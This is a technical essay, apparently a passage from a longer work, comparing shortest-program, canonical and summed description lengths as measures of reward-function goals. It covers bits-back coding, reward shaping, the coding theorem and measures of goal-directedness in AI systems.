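Nate Soares argues in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* for adding up the weights of all programs that compute the same function, where an n-bit program has weight 2⁻ⁿ. Two 17-bit programs then count as much as one 16-bit program, because 2 × 2⁻¹⁷ = 2⁻¹⁶, and 256 programs of equal length count as much as one that is 8 bits shorter.

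His reason is that some bits in a program only record arbitrary choices. A programmer who draws a three-dimensional scene has to choose an origin and the directions of the axes. Recording these choices makes the code longer, but any other choice would have worked with code of about the same length. If there are 256 possible origins, naming one takes 8 bits, and counting all 256 equivalent programs subtracts those 8 bits from the measured complexity.

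Physics has many conventions of this kind. A description of the universe needs an origin and a state of rest, and the laws are the same whichever a physicist picks. Giving only the distances between particles would avoid the need for an origin, but Soares argues that the description would still have to list the particles in some order. He adds that modern physics forces everyone to choose a gauge, though he admits that his grasp of the subject is tenuous. He takes this as evidence that the universe is simpler when measured by the sum over its programs than by its shortest program.

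He also appeals to prediction. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, gives every program a weight of 2^(−length) and discards those that the data contradict. Suppose the remaining programs are one 4-bit program that predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs that predict a 1. The total weights for 0 and 1 are 2/32 and 3/32, so the method assigns a probability of 60% to a 1, although the shortest program predicts a 0. Readers of the post replied that specialists already knew this, and that for finite strings the complexity calculated from the summed weights differs from the length of the shortest program by at most a constant.

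The argument from prediction applies directly to goals. An observer predicting a system's next action should add up the weights of all the rewards that predict the same action, whether or not one of them is especially short.

### Dead code

Padding programs with code that does nothing cannot inflate the count without limit if the language is prefix-free. Inserting d bits that the machine ignores creates 2^d new programs that compute the same reward, but each is d bits longer, so together they weigh only as much as the original. If padding needed no other bits, these equal contributions would still add up to infinity over all values of d. But a prefix-free language has to mark where the padding begins and ends, which takes extra bits and so lowers the weight of the padded programs.

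For example, let a program open with any number of comments, each beginning with the marker 111, and let the weights of all possible comments add up to 1/8. The versions of a program with one comment then add 1/8 of its original weight, those with two comments add 1/64, and so on, for a total factor of

1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 8/7.

This same factor applies to every program, so it also applies to every reward and every class. It lowers every summed length by log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits, and leaves all comparisons between goals unchanged.

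If the language allows comments before every instruction, a program with n instructions gains a factor of (8/7)ⁿ, so long programs gain more than short ones. This gain only offsets the length that comments add to the code. Reserving 111 for comments uses up an eighth of the code space at every instruction, which in an ideal code makes each real instruction 0.19 bits longer than it would be in a language without comments. Summing over all encodings removes exactly these extra bits, but the length of the shortest program still includes them, even though that program contains no comments.

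Dead code after the end of a program doesn't change the program's probability. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Leon Lang describes a machine that reads an endless string of random bits from left to right. The chance that the string starts with a given 10-bit description is 2⁻¹⁰, whatever bits come after it.

Padding distorts comparisons if the language allows it for only some rewards. Suppose every 21-bit string that begins with 0 encodes the same reward. This reward has 2²⁰ code words, so its shortest length is 21 and its summed length is 1. A rival with a single 10-bit code word is simpler by the shortest-member measure but more complex by the sum. As with canonicalisers, the best protection is to fix the language before looking at any goals. Lang reports an argument from Cole Wyeth that switching to another universal machine can change the weights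 of hypotheses by more than any constant factor, so the choice of language can matter a great deal even when nobody has rigged it.

### Getting bits back

The summed length is also the number of bits needed to send the goal, after subtracting any other data conveyed by the choice of encoding. Suppose a goal has eight interchangeable encodings of 12 bits each, and a sender wants to send a receiver both the goal and an unrelated file. They agree on an order for the eight encodings and number them from 0 to 7. The sender reads the next three bits of the file, say 101, as the number 5 and transmits encoding 5. The receiver decodes the reward, works out its class, lists the eight encodings and sees that the sender chose number 5, which gives back the bits 101. The message used 12 bits and delivered 3 bits of the file, so the goal itself took 9 bits, which equals the summed length, −log₂(8 × 2⁻¹²).

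This technique is called bits-back coding. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit it to Wallace in 1990 and then to Hinton and van Camp in 1993. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp wanted to measure how much information a trained network's weights contain. A network often works about as well with slightly different weights, so specifying every weight to many decimal places wastes bits. In their scheme, the sender uses random bits to pick precise weights from a distribution of acceptable ones, then sends them with the network's errors on the training data. The receiver can then reconstruct the correct outputs, run the same learning algorithm, recover the distribution and work out which random bits the sender used. Hinton and van Camp subtract those bits from the number needed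 to send the weights.

When the encodings have different lengths, the sender has to balance keeping messages short against carrying more extra bits. The example class from the definition of the three measures had code words of 8, 9, 9 and 12 bits and a summed length of 6.96 bits.

| How the sender chooses | Average length | Bits of other data carried | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the 8-bit word | 8 | 0 | 8 |
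| all four words equally often | 9.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| in proportion to 2^(−length) | 8.61 | 1.65 | 6.96 |

Frey and Hinton's *Efficient stochastic source coding and an application to a Bayesian network* showed that the last rule is the best possible and can have a lower net cost than always sending the shortest word. Its net cost is exactly the summed length. Hinton and van Camp point out that the same formula appears in physics. If length is treated as energy, the net cost is a free energy, which is the average energy minus the entropy. Its minimum is minus the logarithm of a sum over all states.

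The savings in large neural networks are real but modest. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) describes a method that cuts the storage of language models already compressed with SliceGPT by 3–5%, without retraining. In these models, one can rotate certain weight matrices and undo the rotation in neighbouring ones without changing the output. The method saves space by using other data to choose the rotation. It also needs a canonical form, so the sender first turns the weights to a standard direction, which lets the receiver work out which rotation was applied afterwards. The length of the canonical form does not affect the saving.

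Bits-back coding needs other data to send along with the message. He and colleagues had plenty, since a language model has many layers to store, but a goal attribution is usually a single short statement. An observer with nothing else to send can instead design a new code that gives each class one codeword. By the converse of the Kraft inequality, there is such a code in which each class's codeword has length L_sum, rounded up. The example class would get a 7-bit codeword, one bit shorter than its shortest member's codeword in the old code.

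### Why the number of rewards is not enough

Under potential shaping, every goal's class of rewards has the same size. Counting rewards and ignoring program lengths, on the grounds that a goal with more rewards is easier to hit by chance, therefore cannot distinguish between goals. Let V be the set of all shaping terms γΦ(s') − Φ(s). V is a linear space, because sums and multiples of shaping terms are also shaping terms. The shaping class of a reward R consists of R plus each member of V. Adding R' − R to every member of this class gives the class of another reward R'. This moves the whole class without stretching it, like sliding a line in a plane onto a parallel line. Even the reward that is zero everywhere, which expresses no goal, has a class of the same size.

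Positive scaling does not distinguish one goal from another, because it extends every class in the same way (a line becomes a half-plane), except the class that expresses no goal. S'-redistribution also adds a linear space, which depends on the environment and not on R. Counting only rewards between −1 and 1 makes the sizes unequal, but the differences need not reflect a difference in the goal. For example, suppose a state has two actions that both lead back to it, so that shaping changes both rewards by the same amount. The rewards 1 and −1 cannot shift at all, while 0.5 and −0.5 can shift by up to 0.5 in either direction, even though an agent prefers the same action under both.

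The summed length can still tell shaping classes apart, because it weighs each reward by its programs. Consider a 1,024-cell grid where the episode never ends and the reward is 1 for each step that finishes in cell 700, which takes 10 bits. Now shape this reward with every potential that has a whole number from 0 to 255 in each cell. A shaped version takes 8,192 bits for the potential, plus, say, 5 bits to announce that a potential follows. There are 2⁸¹⁹² of them, with a total weight of

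2⁸¹⁹² × 2^(−(10 + 5 + 8192)) = 2⁻¹⁵.

Naming one of N potentials takes log₂ N bits, which divides the weight of each shaped reward by N, and summing over all N potentials cancels that factor. Together the shaped rewards add 2⁻¹⁵ to the unshaped reward's 2⁻¹⁰, which lowers the goal's length from 10 bits to 9.96. A goal with two target cells drops from 20 bits to 19.96. Counting the enormous family of equivalent rewards therefore shortens every goal's description by the same 0.04 bits.

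Soares's argument from physics is therefore weaker for shaping than the similarity between potentials and gauges suggests. A physicist has to choose some gauge, but a reward needs no potential, so the shortest program doesn't have to encode one. Summing over encodings would make a big difference in a language that required every reward to list its potential in full. The shortest version of "1 per step in cell 700" would then take 8,202 bits, but the summed length would still be at most 10 bits.

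### Behaviours that suit more rewards

Under the relation "same optimal policies", classes do differ in size. For example, an agent in a start state can go left to end state A or right to a hub, and from the hub to end state B or C. Once in an end state, it stays there forever. Each state the agent can enter has its own reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1, which the agent gets for each step that finishes there. A policy is a choice of direction at the start and another at the hub, so there are four policies.

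With γ near 1, the agent's return depends almost entirely on which end state it reaches, so it should go to the best one. A is the best of the three with probability 1/3. Going left is then optimal, but an optimal policy must also choose the better of B and C at the hub. Each is equally likely to be better, so the two policies that go left are each optimal with probability 1/6. B and C are each the best of the three with probability 1/3, and in each case only one policy is optimal.

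| Policy | Share of rewards, γ near 1 | Share of rewards, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| left, and B at the hub | 1/6 | 0.175 |
| left, and C at the hub | 1/6 | 0.175 |
| right, then B | 1/3 | 0.325 |
| right, then C | 1/3 | 0.325 |

(For any γ, left is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ/6. At γ = 0 only the next state's reward counts, and left and right are equally likely.)

Taking minus log₂ of these shares gives a length of 2.58 bits for each policy that goes left and 1.58 bits for each that goes right. This one-bit difference comes from the layout of the map. If there were nine end states beyond the hub instead of two, each policy that goes right would be optimal for 1/10 of rewards and each that goes left for 1/90. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) calls such a share an optimality probability and uses it to study which actions an agent is likely to take when nobody knows its reward.

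Measuring a goal by the size of its class can make a simple sparse reward infinitely complex. "1 per step in A" and "1 per step in B" are equally long, and the second belongs to a class with a share of 1/3. But under "1 per step in A", the agent can go anywhere from the hub, so two policies are optimal. Random rewards for B and C are equal with probability zero, so the class of rewards with this tie has size zero and its length is infinite. Sparse rewards often create ties (the goal reward on the three-by-three grid had 16 optimal policies), and a measure of goals should not treat them as infinitely complex. Weighting rewards by the length of their programs avoids the problem, because a reward that creates a tie still has substantial weight if its program is short.

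### Scoring a policy by the rewards it suits

Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera used counts like these to measure goal-directedness in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. The idea first appeared in a forum post, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, which calls the model "somewhat hacky and inelegant". It compares three ways to draw a policy at random:

- Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks a random action in each state.
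- Uniform reward sampling (URS) gives every transition a random reward between −1 and 1, then picks an optimal or nearly optimal policy for that reward.
- Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) does the same, but gives random rewards to only a few randomly chosen transitions and leaves the rest at or near zero.

The goal-directedness of a policy π is a ratio of two of these probabilities, for example

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS).

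USS can replace URS in the numerator, and the ratio of USS to URS indicates the sparsity of the rewards that suit the policy. If several policies are optimal for a reward, each gets only part of that reward's weight, so ties no longer cause problems.

In the hub example with γ near 1, UPS gives each policy a probability of 1/4, and G is 4/3 for each policy that goes right and 2/3 for each that goes left. Log₂ G is the number of bits needed to list the policy's actions minus the length −log₂ P(π | URS). This is 2 − 1.58 = 0.42 bits for going right and 2 − 2.58 = −0.58 bits for going left. G is a summed measure, but it treats all rewards as equally likely or favours sparse ones. Xu and Rivera point out that measures by Orseau and colleagues and by Kosoy can weight goals by description length instead.

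Even ten states with four actions each allow 1,048,576 policies, too many to estimate G by counting. Xu and Rivera therefore train a classifier on an equal mix of URS and UPS policies. If the classifier outputs a probability p that a policy came from URS, then G = p/(1 − p) by Bayes' rule. In the hub example, a perfect classifier would output 4/7 for going right and 2/5 for going left. It would identify a policy's origin correctly only 58% of the time, because both methods can produce all four policies.

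**Small random environments.** The first experiment used 10,000 deterministic environments with ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and a way to stay put in every state. The policy was optimal for a random reward in half of them and random in the other half. The most useful clue to a policy's origin was how often it stayed in the same state forever, followed by the number of states within reach along its path and then the time it took to fall into a loop. Policies with higher ratings stayed put less and kept more options open, as in the hub example. A neural network did no better than logistic regression, and combining clues raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points. Classifiers using the same clues could not tell USS policies from URS policies, so the experiment gave no evidence that they detected sparsity.

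Policies differ even less on this measure when the transition probabilities are random too. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 rewards in such environments, and the most common optimal policy came up only one to three times. If these environments were as large as the others, an even distribution over a million policies would give much the same result, but so would a mildly uneven one. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) proved that, for any fixed reward on states that is not the same everywhere, every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal when the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random. For any two policies, swapping the transition probabilities of their actions wherever they choose differently turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an equally likely one where the other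 is. Averaged over all such environments, G is therefore 1 for every policy, and any difference in a single environment comes from that environment's structure.

**Taxi.** The second experiment used a game in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and deliver them, with 500 states and six actions. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on dense random rewards and 50 on rewards for about 1% of states, then trained 40 graph neural networks to tell the two kinds apart. The networks did this well on policies like those in the training set, but the tests on other policies went badly:

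- Policies trained on the game's own reward, which the researchers considered somewhat sparse, came out as strongly dense.
- Policies from a planning algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, came out about the same, although the researchers had expected them to look more goal-directed.
- Changing 70 to 80 actions in a policy, so that the taxi got stuck in loops, left its rating roughly unchanged.

They suspect that the classifiers were mostly measuring how often a policy stays where it is. An earlier post, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, reported that the classifiers correctly predicted such unfamiliar cases, but the paper calls these tests inconclusive.

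This is difficult partly because a policy does not determine whether its reward is sparse. The game gives 20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and −1 for any other move, so every move has a non-zero reward. If the discount factor is 0.99, as in the experiment, and the episode ends only on delivery, shaping can change these rewards to 120 for a delivery, −9 for an illegal action and 0 for everything else, without changing which policies are optimal. Xu and Rivera explain the dense rating differently. They point out that a taxi can earn the delivery bonus only once, while an agent trained on random rewards can return to a rewarding state repeatedly.

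In the last experiment, the researchers trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B further on school mathematics problems. Dense training counted errors on every token (a word or piece of a word), while sparse training counted them on one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier then predicted from a model's internal activations which training the model had received. On models trained with a different set of problems, it put the three kinds in the right order, with an accuracy above 70% for the dense kind. It also labelled a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which gives one signal per text, as sparse with about 66% accuracy.

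We can learn little about goals from these results. If training picks new random tokens each time, the expected error on one token equals the average error on all of them, at least for texts of equal length. The sparse and dense versions therefore have the same objective in expectation and differ only in how noisy each update is. The classifier may well have detected traces of that noise. Xu and Rivera warn that it could be detecting features of fine-tuning in general, and they tested it on only one type of model.

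Later papers measure goal-directedness differently. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that G, like several other measures, does not separate goal-directedness from capability, so it tests how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* counts the policies that satisfy a goal rather than the rewards that a policy suits. In its gridworld experiment, widening the goal from one square to four lowered an optimal policy's score for that goal, because doing well at an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. G has a similar effect, since a reward with many optimal policies gives each of them little weight. But G also raises a policy's score for every additional reward that it suits, even if those rewards have nothing else in common.

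## When the three measures agree and when they come apart

In the languages used so far, the shortest-member, canonical and summed lengths of a goal can differ by thousands of bits. In a universal language whose programs can read a description of the environment, they differ by at most a constant. This follows from the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974.

### The agreement theorem

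Suppose that four conditions hold:

- Each environment has finitely many states and actions, and its transition probabilities and discount factor are rational numbers.
- Each reward is a finite table of rational numbers.
- The language is universal and prefix-free, and its programs can read a full description of the environment at no cost.
- The canonicaliser c is computable, meaning that some program reads an environment and a reward table, prints the representative of the reward's class and halts.

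Then there is a constant k_c, the same for every environment and every class C, such that

L_can(C) ≤ L_sum(C) + k_c.

Since L_sum ≤ L_min ≤ L_can always holds, all three lengths are within k_c bits of each other.

The table of optimal actions meets the last condition if the program uses exact fractions. With real numbers that it can only approximate, the program might never determine whether two actions are exactly tied, and so might never finish the table. Value-adjusted levelling also meets the condition if its policy π follows a simple rule such as "choose every action equally often" and the program divides the result by its largest absolute value.

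To prove the inequality, feed the machine fair coin tosses as its program, and let m(R) be the probability that it prints R. Then apply c to whatever it prints. The probability of ending up with a particular table Q is

ν(Q) = the sum of m(R) over all rewards R with c(R) = Q.

If Q is the canonical reward of C, these rewards are exactly the members of C, so this is the sum in the definition of the summed length:

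ν(Q) = 2^(−L_sum(C)).

The function ν is a semimeasure, meaning its values are never negative and add up to at most 1. Here they add up to less than 1 because some coin tosses produce programs that never halt. It is also lower semicomputable. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) defines a lower semicomputable number as the limit of a rising sequence of rational numbers that an algorithm can compute. For ν, the algorithm runs all programs in parallel. Whenever an ℓ-bit program prints a reward R, the algorithm computes c(R) and adds 2^(−ℓ) to its estimate for the table c(R). The estimates never fall and converge to ν, although the algorithm cannot determine how close they are at any moment.

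By the coding theorem, every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν has a constant k such that K(x) ≤ −log₂ν(x) + k for all x. Taking x = Q gives

L_can(C) = K(Q) ≤ −log₂ν(Q) + k = L_sum(C) + k,

which completes the proof.

Grünwald and Vitányi give the constant as K(ν) plus a term that depends only on the machine. A program for ν consists of c and a routine for running all programs, so k_c is at most the length of c plus a fixed overhead. The theorem can therefore hold even though a canonicaliser may select an extremely long member. For example, a computable rule could send "1 for reaching cell 700" to a version shaped with an incompressible 8,184-bit potential, but the rule's program would have to contain those 8,184 bits, and k_c would grow accordingly.

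### Why the coding theorem is true

The choice between using the shortest description and summing over all descriptions dates from the start of the field. In 1960 Ray Solomonoff proposed giving a sequence the probability 2^(−N) if its shortest description has N digits. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) also quotes him as thinking that, if a sequence has several descriptions, each should get some weight. By the coding theorem, the two proposals are equivalent up to a constant factor. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) remarks that this was not obvious in advance, because an outcome with only long descriptions might still be probable if it had many of them.

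A reader of Soares's *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* gave the intuition that if 2^k programs of length n all do the same job, about n − k bits should be enough to specify that job. There are at most 2^n programs of n bits, so at most 2^(n−k) classes can have 2^k of them each. For example, with n = 30 and k = 10, we can run all 30-bit programs side by side, apply c to each output, and add a class to a list when its 1,024th program halts. The list never has more than 2²⁰ entries, so 20 bits are enough to give a class's position on it. Anyone who knows n and k can rebuild the list and look up the class.

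In general the reader does not know n and k, and a class has programs of many lengths. The proof in Leon Lang's *The coding theorem* deals with both problems. It is about single strings, but applying c to every output turns it into a proof for classes. Run programs of all lengths in parallel, and keep a running total of each class's weight. Whenever a total first reaches a threshold 2^(−n), give the class a new code word of n + 1 bits. If the class's only programs are 1,024 programs of 30 bits, it collects these code words:

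| Programs that have halted | Weight so far | New code word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁻³⁰ | 31 bits |
| 2 | 2⁻²⁹ | 30 bits |
| 4 | 2⁻²⁸ | 29 bits |
| … | … | … |
| 1,024 | 2⁻²⁰ | 21 bits |

The code words take up 2⁻³¹ + 2⁻³⁰ + … + 2⁻²¹ of the code space, which is slightly less than the class's weight of 2⁻²⁰. The same holds for every class, so all the code words together satisfy the Kraft inequality. Lang proves that one can assign each code word immediately, without knowing later lengths or changing earlier code words. To decode a word, a reader reruns the process until it assigns that word, then prints the canonical reward of the class that received it.

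The last code word is at most two bits longer than the summed length (here, 21 bits compared with 20). The rest of the constant is the length of the decoding program. Lang notes that the theorem needs prefix-free programs, because without them it holds only up to a logarithmic error.

### The sparse target in a universal language

In a universal language with access to the environment, "where the episode ends" can replace the goal cell's number. The goal reward then takes only a few more bits to describe than the step cost, whatever the size of the grid. Similarly, "1 in the cell where climbing stops" is a short description for the hill, provided that the environment's description includes the heights.

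One can reach this conclusion without thinking of such phrases. Consider the rule "take the member with the fewest non-zero entries, scale its largest entry to size 1, and break ties alphabetically", applied to rewards that order all policies the same way. A program can apply this rule on a deterministic grid. It sets the entries for impossible transitions to zero, then tries larger and larger sets of possible moves, solving linear equations to check whether shaping can make the reward zero on all the others. On the 1,024-cell grid, with the goal cell away from the walls, the rule returns the goal reward. That reward is non-zero on four moves, and adding any other potential makes it non-zero on more than four, because the two moves between neighbouring cells with non-zero potentials cannot both have zero reward.

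The designer's sparse reward is therefore itself a canonical form. By the theorem, it is longer than the shortest member by at most the length of this rule plus the fixed overhead, regardless of grid size. Other members of the class have no such guarantee, and most of the shaped versions still take more than 8,000 bits.

### The size of the constant

*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Kolmogorov concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. The goals "reach cell 700" and "reach cells 12 and 700" differ by only about ten bits, so a difference of a few hundred bits between languages could change which goal is more complex.

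Even a small constant can matter. In a reply he added to his post, Soares supposes, very generously, that the constant is 10 bits, and notes that this is still a factor of 1,024 in probability. The longer programs for an object could then together have up to 1,024 times the weight of the shortest one. The shortest program might account for 99% of the total weight or only about 0.1%, and Soares thinks our laws of physics are closer to the second case.

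Bauwens and colleagues give two examples of how much the details depend on the machine. On some universal machines, every complexity is an even number, and on others every complexity is odd, at least for programs that need not be prefix-free. No two objects can differ by exactly one bit on such a machine. One can also build a prefix-free machine on which each string has exactly one program of each length from some minimum upwards. If the minimum is ℓ, the weights add up to

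2^(−ℓ) + 2^(−ℓ−1) + 2^(−ℓ−2) + … = 2^(−(ℓ−1)),

so the summed length of every string is exactly one bit below its shortest length. On this machine the two measures rank all individual rewards in the same order, but they can still disagree about classes, since one class may have many short members and another only one.

The theorem does give a test for when the choice of measure cannot matter. Suppose that the summed length of C₁ is more than k_c bits below that of C₂. Then

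L_can(C₁) ≤ L_sum(C₁) + k_c < L_sum(C₂).

The largest of the three lengths for C₁ is below the smallest for C₂, so C₁ is simpler by every measure. On the 1,024-cell grid, a typical reward made to fit an arbitrary policy takes about 2,046 bits, two for each cell outside the goal, while a single-cell goal takes about 10 bits. A constant of a few hundred bits doesn't change which is simpler. On the three-by-three grid, where the made-to-fit reward takes only 16 bits plus overhead, the same constant makes the test useless.

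### If the environment is not given

A program that cannot read the environment cannot look up where the episode ends, so the goal reward again needs its 10-bit cell number. The step penalty can still be the same for every transition, possible or not.

The canonicaliser must also contain any information it uses about the environment. In the maze with one path between any two cells, the table of optimal actions takes about 2,000 bits and the designer's reward takes 10. The inequality still holds for this maze, because building the map into the canonicaliser adds about 2,000 bits to k_c. But no single constant works for all mazes, since larger mazes have longer maps.

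One way to restore a uniform constant is to measure the environment and the goal together, as the length of the shortest program that prints both. The proof then works for environment-goal pairs instead of rewards. Each total includes the description of the environment, which roughly cancels when we compare two goals in the same maze. If the mazes are different, the gap between the totals mostly reflects the mazes.

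Another option is to count two rewards as the same goal only if they differ by shaping and positive scaling on all transitions, including impossible ones. A canonicaliser for that relation needs only γ and the lists of states and actions, not the map. However, the goal reward and the step cost may then express different goals, as they did in the EPIC calculation for three states.

### Languages that cannot run programs

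The decoder in the proof is a program, so the universal language can include it by adding only a constant to the description length. Tables, lists of feature weights and short formulas cannot express the decoder, so in these languages the gap can grow without limit.

For example, suppose an agent faces 100 separate choices between left and right, and no choice affects what happens later. A reward table has 200 entries of 8 bits each, so every table is 1,600 bits long. The shortest-member and canonical lengths are therefore the same for every goal, 1,600 bits.

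The summed length behaves very differently. Take a goal that prefers a particular action in each state. Of the 65,536 possible pairs of values in one state, 32,640 give the preferred action the larger value, so each state adds

−log₂(32,640/65,536) = 1.006 bits,

for a total of 100.6 bits. This is close to the length in a universal language, where "1 for the action on this list and 0 for the other" takes 100 bits for the list and a constant for the rest. With 1,000 choices, the gap between the sum and the other two measures grows from about 1,500 bits to about 15,000. In this case, summing makes up for the main weakness of the table language, which is that it forces every reward to specify exact values when only their order matters.

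If the language consists of weighted sums of features, it may be unable to express the canonical form. The reward "1 for entering the goal cell" needs a single feature. Its value-adjusted form depends on how soon a randomly moving agent would reach the goal from each cell, and no weight on that feature can express this. The canonical length is then infinite, although the shortest member is only a few bits long.

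### When no program can sort the rewards

If an environment has infinitely many states, a computable canonicaliser may not exist. For example, if the states are numbered 0, 1, 2, …, any program q defines a reward that is 1 in state n if q halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. One can compute the reward in state n by running q for n steps, but the reward is zero everywhere exactly when q never halts. A canonicaliser that always recognised the zero reward could therefore decide which programs halt. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve. Grünwald and Vitányi make the related point that one cannot confirm that a program computes a given function by checking it on infinitely many arguments.

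Without a canonicaliser there is no canonical length, but for finite classes we can still bound the gap between the shortest member's length and the summed length. Levin proved in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements* (2014) that this gap is at most the information the class contains about the halting problem, up to logarithmic terms. *On the Conditional Complexity of Sets of Strings* (2019) gives an explicit bound. If s is the summed length, rounded up, the shortest member has at most s + 2K(s) bits, plus a constant and a term for information about halting. For s = 1,000, 2K(s) is less than 40 bits, apart from a constant.

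In theory, a class can have a large gap. An example is the set of all 1,000-bit strings that have no description much shorter than themselves. Each member takes about 1,000 bits to describe, but together they make up most of the 1,000-bit strings. A machine fed with coin tosses prints some 1,000-bit string fairly often, because it only needs a short instruction to copy the next 1,000 tosses. The summed length is therefore about 20 bits plus a constant. But selecting these strings requires knowing which shorter programs halt and what they print. Levin argues that no natural or artificial process can generate such a set, so nobody could apply a relation that grouped rewards this way.

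#### Rewards that a program lists for ever

A reward can be 1 on some set A of states and 0 elsewhere, with a program that lists the members of A one by one without ever indicating that the list is complete. Robert Solovay proved in 1977 that the shortest such program is at most three times as long as the summed length, plus a logarithmic term. Vereshchagin, who quotes this theorem in *Kolmogorov complexity of enumerating finite sets*, reduced the factor to two for finite sets. *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov, 2023) extended this to all sets. A set with a summed length of 100 bits therefore has a program of about 200 bits or less, apart from the logarithmic term. The best possible factor is between one and two, so the true gap may be small.

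The usual proof fails because the output of such a program is never final. A program that has listed states 3 and 7 may add state 12 later. A decoder can keep candidate lists, and every set with a weight of at least 2^(−k) must end up as one of them. If the programs halted, 2^k candidates would be enough, because no more than 2^k sets can have that much weight. Here, a candidate that matches many programs at one point may match none later, and the decoder can add states to a candidate but cannot remove any.

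Vereshchagin handles this with a strategy for a game devised by the logician Donald Martin. The strategy uses K(K + 1)/2 candidates, where K = 2^(k+1), so naming one takes roughly 2k bits, which explains the factor of two. For k = 10, there are about 2.1 million candidates, and naming one takes about 21 bits. Ageev proved that any winning strategy in Martin's game needs a number of candidates proportional to K², so improving the factor requires a different approach. Shekhovtsov and colleagues reduce the question to another game, "Cats versus Ants", in which short programs (the cats) have to end up at the same sets as large groups of random programs (the ants). This game may be winnable with far fewer candidates.

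#### Endless tables of which only the beginning matters

An agent that has visited only the first n states of an infinite environment gives an observer no evidence about the rewards in the other states. The observer may therefore want to group all infinite reward tables that begin with the same n entries into one class. Suppose each entry is 0 or 1. Levin conjectured that the shortest program and the summed length for such a class differ by at most a constant. Péter Gács disproved this in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983), showing that for infinitely many beginnings the gap exceeds a version of the inverse Ackermann function of n, which grows extremely slowly. Day (2009) raised this lower bound to the order of log log n.

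These gaps are unbounded, but small in practice. Even for a million entries, log₂ log₂ n is only about 4.3. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also shows that the gap is at most the number of bits needed to describe the summed length, plus a constant. For a summed length of 1,000 bits, that is less than 20 bits plus the constant, and ignoring Gács's result would cause a smaller error than ignoring the constant.

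### Limited computing time

The decoder for the coding theorem may have to run an enormous number of programs. To decode the 21-bit word in the example, it has to wait for 1,024 particular programs to halt, among about a billion 30-bit programs and all the programs of other lengths. The word is short, but nobody could use it to look up a reward. The proof no longer works if descriptions count only when a program can decode them in a reasonable time.

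A fast canonicaliser does not solve this problem, because the decoder still has to find the programs whose outputs it will canonicalise. This is true even of value-adjusted levelling, which only requires solving a set of linear equations. Levin notes that results of this kind usually carry over to programs with limited memory but often not to programs with limited time, because of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

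Computer scientists have recovered part of the coding theorem by letting the decoder use random bits. The randomized complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a time limit with probability at least 2/3. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a coding theorem for this kind of complexity that needs no unproven assumptions. But *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) explains that this theorem, by Lu and Oliveira and later Zimand, applies to a variant that allows exponential time, and that its descriptions are longer than the ideal −log₂ of the probability. Before the 2024 paper, nobody had an optimal coding theorem for polynomial time, except for distributions whose probabilities a fast algorithm can compute directly. Such a theorem would guarantee only that a short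 description exists, not that it can be found quickly.

None of this is necessary for shaping, because one can write down the version with no potential directly. The shortest and summed lengths stay close under any time limit that allows this version to run. Time limits matter for classes whose many long programs have no such obvious default, and where the only known way to find a short description is to run the programs and see which ones agree.

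## What the choice does to measures of goal-directedness

Several measures of goal-directedness rest on the idea that a system pursues a goal if describing the goal takes far fewer bits than describing the behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives three examples. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the goal of reaching the ground does, because someone using the goal would still have to explain why the stone follows a parabola. For the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description is mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is in between, because "start heating if it is too cold" is about as long as "keep the temperature near the setting".

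In the 1,024-cell maze with one path between any two cells, a list of the best moves takes 2,046 bits and the goal cell takes 10. An obvious score for a policy π is therefore

K(π) − L(C),

where C is a class of equivalent rewards for which π is optimal, and L is the shortest-member, canonical or summed length. If several classes qualify, the observer uses the one with the highest score. One would expect the choice of L to matter a great deal here. In a universal language it hardly matters, because the score is close to zero for every policy.

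### Why the difference collapses

If the environment is finite and programs can read its description without it counting toward their length, as in the agreement theorem, two short programs are enough to make the score useless.

The first is a planner. It reads a reward R, tries every policy and prints the best one, or the alphabetically first if several tie. If the planner is k_p bits long and prints π, then

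K(π) ≤ K(R) + k_p.

In the maze, the optimal policy takes 10 bits plus the length of the planner, compared with 2,046 bits when written as a list. The list is longer only because it has to store the actions that the planner finds by search.

The second program is a k_w-bit wrapper that reads π and prints the made-to-fit reward, which is 0 for doing what π does and −1 for anything else. So some reward that suits π is at most K(π) + k_w bits long.

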